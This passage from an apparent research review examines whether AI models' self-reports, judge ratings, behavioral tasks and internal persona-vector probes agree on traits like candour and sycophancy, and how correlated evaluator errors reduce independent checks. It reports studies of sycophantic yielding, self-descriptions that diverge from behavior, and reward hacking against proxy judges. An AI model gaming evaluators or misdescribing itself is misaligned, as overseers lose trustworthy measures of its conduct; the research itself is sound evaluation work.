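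The responsiveness result matters most for the proposal to check one method against another. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings, so a developer who checked the questionnaire only against the judges' ratings would have concluded that it worked.

Human ratings make it possible to test whether all three methods reflect just one thing. Suppose a single factor, ideally responsiveness itself, is the only reason the methods correlate. Let a, b and c be its correlations with self-reports, judge ratings and human ratings, none of them negative. Then:

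- self-reports and judge ratings correlate at ab;
- human and judge ratings correlate at bc;
- self-reports and human ratings correlate at ac.

The product of the first two is ab²c, which cannot exceed ac because b² cannot exceed 1. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. (Contreras gives 0.32, probably from unrounded figures.) The actual correlation was 0.18. The three correlations would fit exactly only if the factor accounted for about 170% of the variation in the judges' ratings, which is impossible.

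Random error in the human ratings does not remove the problem, because it lowers c and so reduces ac and ab²c in the same proportion. The test suggests that self-reports and judges share something that human raters do not. If the human raters are right about responsiveness, this would be a shared error.

Twenty-five models are too few to settle whether there is a single factor. Contreras resampled the 25 models with replacement thousands of times and recalculated the shortfall each time. The estimate was −0.14, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.07. The interval includes zero, so a single factor remains possible. Models from the same developer also resemble one another, so the 25 provide less information than 25 unrelated models would. An earlier version of the analysis rejected the single factor, but Contreras then found a mistake in the scoring of reversed items, and the corrected result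 was weaker.

A second test of whether 0.53 is significantly higher than 0.18 gave a p-value of 0.042. This is weaker evidence than that p-value would normally be, because Contreras ran the test for only one of the five traits and did not adjust for that choice. The judges also rated 100 answers from each model, while people rated between 7 and 19. An average over more answers is steadier, so it tends to correlate more strongly with any other measure, even if judges and people look for the same thing. The single-factor test does not have this weakness.

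After Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reports and judge ratings rose to 0.67, so these features of style do not explain the shared component, if it is real. Contreras suggests that training may have given models and judges a common idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. But a high responsiveness score means that a model disagreed with 29 statements, so the correlation could also arise because models that disagree more often differ in some other way that judges reward.

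### What instruction training and persona prompts change

Correlations between finished models do not show what happens when someone deliberately changes a self-report. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) studied two such changes. One was instruction training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows requests. Before and after this training, they gave six open models a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals).

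After instruction training, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers varied less between runs on five of the six traits. The correlations between traits also became more like those in people. Self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism. Judged by the questionnaires alone, the training seemed to have produced a coherent personality.

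The researchers then gave 12 instruction-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. A card game measured risk-taking, a word-association test measured social bias, and factual questions measured whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy and whether it stayed the same when they reviewed an answer. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had each model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether it switched. Because the dilemmas had no correct answer, this task measured yielding to a user more than willingness to correct a factual mistake.

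Only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behavior on tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. One model, Qwen3-235B, did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

Unlike Contreras, Han and colleagues looked for links between self-reports and behavior within each model, across changes in the system prompt, the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). If a model describes itself in nearly the same way every time, there is little variation to compare with its behavior. Instruction training had made self-reports steadier, so it may have made any link harder to detect.

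The second change avoids this difficulty because it shifted the self-reports a lot. The researchers prompted models to adopt either an agreeable or a self-regulated persona, then tried to predict from the scores which runs had received such a prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had received the agreeable prompt by roughly 35 to 80, depending on the prompt's wording. The same increase in sycophantic behavior multiplied the odds by between 0.95 and 1.4. The questionnaires also clearly identified the self-regulated persona, but risk-taking behavior did not reliably identify it.

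Persona prompts can therefore change a model's description of itself while barely affecting what it does in these tasks. This makes a questionnaire score risky to use as a target, since the score can rise with little change in behavior.

### Specific questions and shared conversations

Broad personality traits may be the wrong thing to ask about. An agreeable person does not give way in every disagreement, and a question about agreeableness does not mention moral dilemmas. Several of the same researchers addressed this objection in a later study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), by asking 11 models about the specific behavior to be tested. They based the questions on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts an action from a person's intention to perform it and traces that intention to attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control.

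The study used four tasks similar to the earlier ones. In some runs, the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation. In others, the task began in a new conversation with the same settings but no record of the questionnaire. The table shows the average correlation between self-report and behavior within a model. The last column shows how well a model's behavior in one arrangement predicted its behavior in the other.

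| Task and self-report | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence, attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy, intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking, intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Specific questions helped. In a shared conversation, the best Big Five trait for each of the first three tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07, and every interval included zero.

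But the sycophancy result shows that self-report and behavior can agree because they were measured in the same conversation. Each questionnaire came in two versions that described opposite policies, such as judging independently or deferring when uncertain. A model asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it without being told to, so the questionnaire influenced both the self-report and the behavior that followed. The correlation disappeared when the researchers moved the task to a new conversation.

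Self-reports of sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but the behavior changed, and in some models it nearly reversed. For Qwen3-235B, the correlation between sycophantic behavior with and without the questionnaire in view was −0.96. In multitrait-multimethod terms, the shared conversation had become part of both methods. An evaluation that asks about candour and tests it in the same conversation may measure little more than the effect of its own questions.

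After the separation, the link between self-report and behavior held up much better for honesty, which was defined narrowly. The questions were about the value of well-calibrated confidence, and the task measured how the model's confidence related to its accuracy and how that confidence changed on review. The link was also stable for implicit bias, but it ran in the opposite direction. When a model reported a stronger intention to categorize people without bias, it tended to make more stereotyped associations. Such a self-report is informative about the behavior, but taking it at face value would be misleading.

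Models also differed widely around these averages. Across the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Persona prompts did not restore the correlation for any model that had lost it. They made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but in separate conversations the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38, and for sycophancy it reached only 0.09.

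### Two explanations of the gap

These results could mean that self-reports give almost no information about behavior, because training has taught models to describe themselves in a certain way without making them act accordingly. They could also mean that questionnaires and tasks measure different things, possibly both well. In that case, a model's general description of itself need not predict what it does with one user in one situation.

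Two findings support the second reading: specific questions worked better than broad ones in Kocielnik and colleagues' study, and behavior varies with the situation. In Liu and colleagues' study, a model's choices when giving everyday advice and when advising on a task formed very similar profiles, with an average correlation of 0.89. Profiles from first-person choices and from tasks correlated at only 0.63, so no single self-description could match both kinds of behavior perfectly.

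If different content were the main problem, matching the questions to the situations should help a great deal. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tried this with 25 models. They rewrote statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as recommendations. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation that people do so. From 155 such statements they produced 2,262 realistic requests for advice, each with one course of action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. Three people checked that the two actions for each request were evidence for and against the statement.

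Each model answered every request 20 times in its own words, under instructions to recommend one of the two actions. A judge model then identified which action each answer recommended. This is close to a strictly behavioral measure, because the judge did not have to grade any quality of the answer and its choices agreed with the researchers' own labels on all 100 answers they checked.

The models' self-reports predicted their advice poorly. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the requests. The researchers used only requests on which people disagreed, so that an obviously right answer would not drive the result. Self-reports also often failed to rank the models correctly on a trait. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably predict advice that fitted it, and for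 some traits the relationship was negative.

The impulsiveness comparison deserves some caution, because acting impulsively on half of the requests isn't equivalent to scoring at the midpoint of a rating scale. How often a model acts impulsively depends on how tempting the researchers made each impulsive option. Liu and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction, with models describing themselves as more prone to rash action under negative emotion than their choices suggested, by an average of 47.5 percentage points. The failure to rank models is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on where the two scales are centered. Taubenfeld and colleagues show that failure in plots and give no correlation coefficient, so readers can't compare it directly with Contreras's 0.09.

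Kocielnik and colleagues are more hopeful about comparisons between models. They report that models with different self-reports also tend to behave differently, and think questionnaires could still help someone choose a model. Contreras's results and those of Taubenfeld and colleagues, from larger groups of models, suggest otherwise. The specific wording of the questions may explain the disagreement, but no study has yet compared the two kinds of question on the same large group of models.

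### The same gap in people

People's questionnaire answers do not predict their behavior very well either. Kocielnik and colleagues cite reviews in which people's broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behavior above 0.20, while their intentions about a specific behavior correlate with it at about 0.47. A near-zero link between a model's agreeableness and its answers to moral dilemmas is therefore only a little weaker than one would expect from people. Contreras's three correlations between self-reported verbosity and counts of words, disclaimers and offers average 0.24, which would be fairly strong for a human trait.

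Self-ratings agreed less with other people's ratings in models than in Campbell and Fiske's clinical psychology students. The students' self-ratings of talkativeness and assertiveness correlated with their teammates' ratings at about 0.45, while the average correlation for models was 0.09. The teammates had lived with the students, whereas Contreras's raters saw only a handful of answers from each model. But correcting for unreliable ratings should allow for much of this difference, and the corrected correlations for four of the five traits were still between −0.18 and 0.26.

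Contreras notes that people's self-ratings agree most with other people's ratings of them when a trait is easy to observe and carries little moral weight. Verbosity is such a trait, and it is the only one on which models and people showed some agreement. Guardedness is just as easy to observe, judging by how well the raters agreed, but it carries more moral weight. Contreras suggests that training may encourage models to describe themselves as careful whether or not they are. Candour carries at least as much moral weight as caution, so training could easily have the same effect on how models describe their candour.

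People can remember what they intended when the time comes to act, but a model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answers. The correlation of 0.47 for sycophancy in a shared conversation happens to equal the human figure, but the −0.07 from separate conversations is a fairer comparison because a deployed model will rarely have just filled in a questionnaire.

The mismatch between questions and tasks probably explains part of the gap, especially for the Big Five. It does not explain why matching them closely failed in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, or why persona prompts changed self-reports much more than behavior. For broad traits, the first reading fits the evidence better. Specific self-reports can be useful for some models and behaviors, but a developer has to establish this case by case, and the result for sycophancy is negative so far.

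A stronger test of candour would use specific questions, half of them reversed, and put the questions and the tasks in separate conversations. It would also need more models and human ratings of many more answers from each. Contreras estimates that about 50 models would be needed for a good chance of confirming even a correlation of 0.40.

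## What measures of a model's internals add, and what they borrow

Contreras could compare only what models say with what they do. Internal measures require no question, so the model gets no chance to describe itself favorably, and they can score every answer the model writes. But activations come without labels, so researchers have to decide which ones belong to candid answers, usually by using a judge, a description of the trait or a record of the model's behavior.

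### Building a trait direction

The standard recipe produces a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activations themselves. Researchers also call it a persona vector. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built one for altruism in the open model Qwen 2.5-7B:

1. They described the trait in a sentence about benefiting others, often at a cost to oneself.
2. Another language model wrote 50 moral dilemmas.
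3. Qwen answered each dilemma under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be the opposite.
4. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of opposed answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored less.
5. They averaged the activations over the whole of each remaining answer.
6. They took the mean for the altruistic answers and subtracted the mean for the others.
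7. To score a new answer, they multiplied each of its average activations by the matching number in the direction and added up the results. This is called projection.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. If candid answers average (3, 1) and sycophantic answers average (1, 2), the direction is the difference, (2, −1). A new answer with activations (3, 0) scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 6, while one with (1, 1) scores 1. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

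Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. If the answers change as expected, the direction influences the model's output rather than just correlating with it. In a game where Qwen could share $100 with a player who had no say in the split, it gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

### The judge's part in the internal measure

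Filtering by a judge is common. *Persona Matters* (2026) used only answers that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers 240 traits, and a trait qualified only if enough pairs of opposed instructions produced a gap of at least 50 points in a judge's scores. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues consider such a filter necessary because answers that ignore the instruction would blur the difference between the groups. They could not build a direction for some early versions of a model because its answers were incoherent or did not express the trait.

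The filter can also carry a judge's errors into the direction. A simplified model treats the activations of an answer as

h = cu + pw + ε

where c is how candid the answer is, p is how prominent a phrase such as "I have to be honest with you" is, u and w are the directions for candour and for the phrase, and ε is noise. With enough answers the noise averages out, and subtracting the mean of the sycophantic group from the mean of the candid group gives

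v = (Δc)u + (Δp)w

where Δ marks the difference between the two groups. If the judge gives credit for the phrase, more of the answers that pass as candid will contain it. Δp then grows and v tilts toward w. The internal measure then shares the judge's error.

The more answers the judge rejects, the further v tilts. If the instructions already produce clear cases, the judge removes few answers and has little effect on v. But the instructions alone can cause the same problem, because a model told to be candid may call itself candid more often than it answers candidly.

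Different teams' internal measures may even share one judge's errors. GPT-4.1-mini rated answers for Sun and Zhang, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, *Persona Matters* and *Neural Transparency* (2025). *Neural Transparency* chose it partly because it came from a different provider, to avoid having a model evaluate its own responses. That guards against favoritism but not against errors that judges have in common. Moskvoretskii and colleagues went further by checking the judge against human ratings, which showed high agreement, and repeating the evaluation with another judge.

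Sun and Zhang built a second direction, for forgiveness, and used it to steer Qwen in games where another player had wronged it. The judge's ratings of forgiveness rose in every game, but Qwen's choices became less forgiving in several of them, so the direction matched the judge's ratings better than it matched the trait. In a trust game, Qwen wrote of "rebuilding confidence" but sent the other player only about $30, and the judge rated such answers as highly forgiving. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that their evaluation may be circular, since the same judge filtered the examples, rated the results and extracted the choices from the text.

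The prompts also determine which part of a trait the direction covers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for three forms of sycophancy in the answers they used to compute their sycophancy direction: validating the user's emotions, avoiding a direct response to a problematic view, and accepting a doubtful premise. Emotional validation was rare, which they attribute partly to their prompts. Such a direction may fail to detect sycophancy in a model that validates users' emotions but still corrects their factual errors.

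### Nine ways to build a direction for risk-taking

If the source of the examples matters this much, directions for the same trait derived from different sources should behave differently. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Several of them were among the researchers who had found that self-reported sycophancy loses its link to behavior in a new conversation. The team added the same direction to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire and, separately, while it chose how much risk to take.

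The researchers used two tasks and two questionnaires. In one task, the model sees the odds and stakes of a card game and decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. A loss card ends the round with a penalty. In the other, it decides how many times to pump a balloon that earns money with each pump but may burst. One questionnaire asks about the Big Five traits and never mentions risk, so the researchers combined its scores into a profile typical of people who take risks. The other asks how likely the respondent is to do 30 risky things. The researchers read the probability that the model gave to each possible answer rather than sampling answers. This removes random variation between runs.

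The nine methods of building a direction fall into four families. The table gives the median effect of each family, in units of the spread of effects that random directions produced. The researchers counted an effect only if it went the intended way and exceeded 3.5 units.

| Family | Source of the contrast | Methods | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Instructions or intentions to seek or avoid risk in the task | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risky activities) |
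| Own choices | Rounds in which the model itself chose higher or lower numbers | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | Descriptions of a bold or a cautious person | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions | Personality profiles that do not mention risk | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The five methods that used descriptions of a person changed self-report in 31 of 40 tests (five methods, four models and two questionnaires) and behavior in none of 40. Directions from the model's own choices changed behavior in all 16 tests but hardly changed self-report. Only task instructions changed both, in 11 of 16 tests of behavior and 24 of 32 tests of self-report.

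Weak steering does not explain the failure of the descriptions. When Kocielnik and colleagues raised the strength to eight times the standard level, the average effect of the descriptions on behavior stayed within the range produced by random directions. Putting the same texts into the prompt typically moved the models about 11 times as far as standard steering, but the descriptions still mainly affected the models' self-reports.

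The directions from the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers moved them from the card game to the balloon task or back. That effect is too narrow to amount to a trait, so it doesn't show that the directions capture the model's real attitude to risk. The reason may be how the researchers built them. They compared rounds where the model would turn over many cards with rounds where it would turn over few, and those rounds also differed in their odds and stakes. The card-game direction may therefore partly represent a favorable round of cards rather than a willingness to gamble.

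### Surface cues and separate directions

Task instructions seemed to reach something that self-report and behavior have in common. However, one of the instructions was to flip as many cards as possible, and a direction built from it might simply favor large numbers. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 more directions for surface cues, such as quantities, task wording, answer format and agreement with questionnaire items. They then removed from each steering direction whatever it shared with these cues. For a single cue direction q of length 1, the calculation is

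v′ = v − (v · q)q

where v · q is the projection of v on q. After the removal, task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behavior, and at no strength did that remainder exceed the range of random directions. Most of the loss came from the quantity cues. Directions from the model's own choices kept 74%. The effects on self-report fell to about 65% in all three families that had moved it, so surface cues had contributed there too.

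The researchers also measured the angles between directions by their cosine, which is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. Directions that moved behavior were nearly perpendicular to those that moved self-report. Ignoring sign, the average cosine was 0.41 higher between directions that moved the same output than between directions that moved different outputs. In the removal test, the researchers removed everything the behavior-moving directions shared with the self-report families. The task-instruction directions still kept 97% of their effect on behavior, and the own-choice directions kept 92%.

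Two directions can be nearly perpendicular and still rely on the same later steps of the computation. Kocielnik and colleagues tested for this by removing one family's directions from the model's activations at every layer, not just from the steering direction. The effects of other families on the same output then fell to between 32% and 61%. Several directions that predict the same behavior may therefore fail together, even if they look independent based on their angles.

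### Moving report and behavior together or apart

Because the two kinds of direction overlap so little, researchers can combine them almost at will. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed a direction B, which moves behavior, with a direction S, which moves self-report:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS

Here β sets the share of self-report in the mixture, from 0.3 to 0.7, and s is +1 or −1. The researchers then rescaled the result to a standard length. With s = +1, both outputs moved in the same, intended direction in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69–89% depending on the model), so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk, or the reverse. The opposed mixtures worked as well as the matched ones on Qwen and were least effective on Ministral.

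The study shows that self-report and behavior need not agree in these models. Separating them this way takes direct access to the activations, though, and the study does not show that ordinary training would produce such a split. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that agreement between the two is weak evidence of a common disposition. The study covers only one trait, fairly small models and single decisions. In the balloon task, the models also gave only about 4% of their probability to a bare number, so those results rest on a small part of what the models might have written.

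In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, measures of a model's internals cannot all count as one method. A direction extracted from trait descriptions is close to a self-report, one extracted from answers that a judge selected is close to a judge rating, and one extracted from recorded choices is close to a behavioral measure. Agreement between an internal measure and the method it came from may add little evidence, and in Campbell and Fiske's terms it is closer to reliability than to validity. Before counting an internal measure as a separate method, a developer needs to know what data and labels were used to extract it.

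### Comparisons with questionnaires, ratings and social tasks

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) describes a study in which Llama 3.3 70B completed a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, and the researchers fitted internal directions to the scores. When asked to choose five of ten self-descriptions, the model chose differently when steered along the extraversion direction, but half of the ten came from the original questionnaire. The effect vanished when the prompt already described a character, and the researchers saw little change in open-ended answers. Steering along a direction fitted to questionnaire scores thus changed answers to a similar questionnaire but had little visible effect elsewhere.

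Questionnaire results can also depend on a judge. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *PERSONA* that scores on a Big Five questionnaire rose almost linearly with steering strength, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. But they had rewritten the items as scenarios, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the model's responses, so the scores are judge ratings rather than self-reports. The same judge had scored trait expression when the researchers built and tested their directions, though they did compare their judges with human experts and other judge models.

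In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied a more direct kind of self-report. They built probes for four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and ran 100 conversations with each model. After every turn, they asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9, then deleted the question so it could not affect later turns. These are passing states, not traits, but the comparison bears on any measure that begins with a question.

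The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Even among the pairs of model and state with a clear positive link, the probe reading from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. When Martorell and Bianchi read the probe just after the question, as the model began its answer, it explained 13.6%. The question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous answer moved it just as far. The later reading may also be less independent of the rating than it looks, since it comes from the same computation that produces the rating.

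The ratings also had poor discriminant validity. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 cases, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. A more sensitive test, based on the size of the associations, found that they were slightly stronger for the right probe. Ratings of different states had an average correlation of 0.23, compared with −0.10 for probe scores taken before the question, so the ratings probably contain method variance that the probes do not. Larger models did no better at matching a rating to its own probe.

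The probes might be at fault instead, but two checks support them as measures of the emotion a text expresses, which is what their training examples contained. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along each probe, a judge picked the answer with more of the state in 63–97% of comparisons. The probe scores also rose when the researchers told a model to express the state. Neither check can show that the probes measure a state the model keeps out of its text.

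The most encouraging results for internal measures come from Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and looked for features that were active for one reaction but not the other. Because both reactions were to the same situation, a difference in topic could not explain why a feature was active for only one of them.

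Steering with these features changed the advice the model chose in a separate set of situations. The share of extraverted choices was 45% without steering, 66% with positive steering and 40% with negative steering. For openness, the share hardly changed, from 52% without steering to 54% with positive steering and 52% with negative steering. Steering with the usual difference between averages sometimes had larger effects but could make answers unusable. For neuroticism, it raised the share of neurotic choices to 93% but left only 14% of the answers usable.

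The same features also changed performance on social tasks. Steering toward conscientiousness, for example, improved teamwork and the management of responsibilities. The researchers consider these changes consistent with findings about people, but they made the comparison after seeing a wide range of gains and losses, which makes a match easier to find. A language model, checked by an expert, had also helped select the features by looking for visible changes in the trait. Still, the study suggests that contrasting reactions to a situation may capture more of a model's behavior than descriptions of a personality do.

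### Telling the trait from the wording

Successful steering does not prove that a direction is a good measure. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why many directions can steer a model in the same way. For small changes, adding αv to the activations changes the output by about αJv, where α is the strength and J is the matrix describing how the output responds to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, then v and v + v₀ have about the same effect.

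They do not give the same scores, however. The score of an answer with activations h is

h · (v + v₀) = h · v + h · v₀

and the last term can be large even though v₀ does nothing to the output. A direction might therefore steer a model toward candour perfectly well while its scores also depend on something irrelevant, such as the topic. A measure needs its own test on new answers.

For the same reason, a low cosine does not by itself show that two directions represent different things. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two ways of building a direction for five traits in two models. The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet both affected the output in nearly the same way. Their most striking pair pointed in largely opposite directions, so the similar effects could also mean that neither direction did much at the strength they used. Kocielnik and colleagues' case for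 separate directions is stronger because their directions had clearly different effects and they tested what happened after removing the overlap.

The most direct test for candour would separate the trait from its usual wording. Researchers could collect answers that correct the user in plain language and answers that claim to be honest but correct nothing. If a direction tracks candour rather than wording, it should score the plain corrections higher. Paraphrasing is a milder version of this test. When Zhang, Wang and Su reworded their examples, the feature for conscientiousness stayed as selective, but the gap for neuroticism shrank from 274 to 151 of the 500 pairs.

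The direction should also predict corrections in situations unlike those that supplied its examples, and predict them better than it predicts caution or warmth. It should keep most of its predictive power after researchers remove the surface cues they can identify. People or an exact check should sort the examples, so that a judge's preferences cannot enter at that stage. Researchers could start with the candour probes of Baez and colleagues, replacing GPT-5's labels with human ones and refitting the probes to see how many of the scores change.

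## What it means for two methods to fail independently

Human labels would keep a judge's mistakes out of a candour probe, but the probe and the judge might still misread the same answers. Whether two methods are independent depends on what the word means, and people use it for at least three different things:

- **Separate construction.** The methods look different. They use different procedures, data or models, and perhaps different people built them.
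- **Uncorrelated errors.** Across a fixed set of models or answers, the errors of one method do not predict the errors of the other.
- **Survival under training.** One method stays accurate when developers train a model on the other.

Checking a trained model by several methods requires that the methods still fail independently after training. It is much easier to show that the methods were built separately, but that does not guarantee even that their errors are uncorrelated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The errors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.60, the highest of any pair. The errors of the two OpenAI models correlated at only 0.44.

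Two methods whose errors are uncorrelated on current models may still fail together after training. Consider again a judge and a phrase counter that both give credit for the words "I have to be honest with you", and suppose that no current model uses them. The flaw then affects no score, so a researcher who properly measures the correlation between the two methods' errors on current models may find none. If a new model learns the phrase from training on the judge's ratings, the flaw raises both scores.

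*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes a similar possibility in its definition of reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true goal across the behavior of some base policy, such as a model before optimization. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a worse result on the true goal than the base policy did. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the goal was short commutes, and the two were correlated under ordinary human driving. When self-driving cars learned to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than before. The definition doesn't limit how far proxy and goal can diverge in behavior the base policy never produces, and training can lead a model to such behavior.

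Methods with correlated errors can still remain reliable when a model is trained against them. A judge and a human rater might both overrate candour on medical questions, whatever the answer. Their errors would correlate across a mix of questions, but the model could not exploit this, because it does not choose the questions. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) therefore separates errors that depend only on the prompt from errors that depend on the response. Only an error that depends on the response can make one answer to a prompt score higher than another.

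### From correlated errors to an effective number

Suppose J methods measure the same trait on a common scale. The score that method j gives to a case, which may be a model or a single answer, is

x_j = T + e_j

where T is the trait and e_j is the error. This error includes everything other than the trait, both the contribution of the method and random noise. The average of the J scores is T plus the average error, ē, so the quality of the average depends on how much ē varies from case to case.

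Let each error have mean zero and variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two methods. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Taking the average divides the sum by J and so divides its variance by J²:

Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

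With uncorrelated errors, this is just σ²/J. With correlated errors, one can ask how many independent methods would give an equally good average. Setting the variance equal to σ²/J_eff gives the effective number of methods:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Four methods whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent methods. Adding more methods of the same kind helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

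| Error correlation | 2 methods | 4 methods | 9 methods | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli compared the verdicts of nine judges with the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

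The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges would have been correct on about 94%. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The effective number was 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

Newer judges are more accurate, but they share more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 choices between two answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges, and all three were wrong at once 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

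Weaker judges made different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges from different companies. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how many errors each judge makes.

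An average correlation can also hide errors that only some judges share. Hossain and colleagues describe cases where a few judges share a weakness, and the average correlation across the panel can then fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable.

Ignoring the overlap can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. In one set of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues used ten open judges to decide whether one set of answers was better than another. For 28% of samples, the difference was statistically significant when every vote counted as a separate observation, but not when each pair of answers counted once. Evaluators who pool the ratings of several judges to show that training improved candour could make the same mistake.

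Both studies used tasks where each item has a reference answer, which trait ratings often lack. Neither compared judges with other kinds of method, so errors in, say, self-reports and internal measures could be more or less correlated than the judges' errors were.

### Programs written separately

In multi-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and a vote among the programs decides the output. The technique was meant to make software more reliable, on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, decades before anyone used language models as judges.

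Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. In 1984 Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. Two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times as many, and on two of these tests eight programs failed.

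Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. A program can do this by treating one point as the corner of an angle and checking whether the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. These programmers forgot to check for one of the two angles. The omission made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

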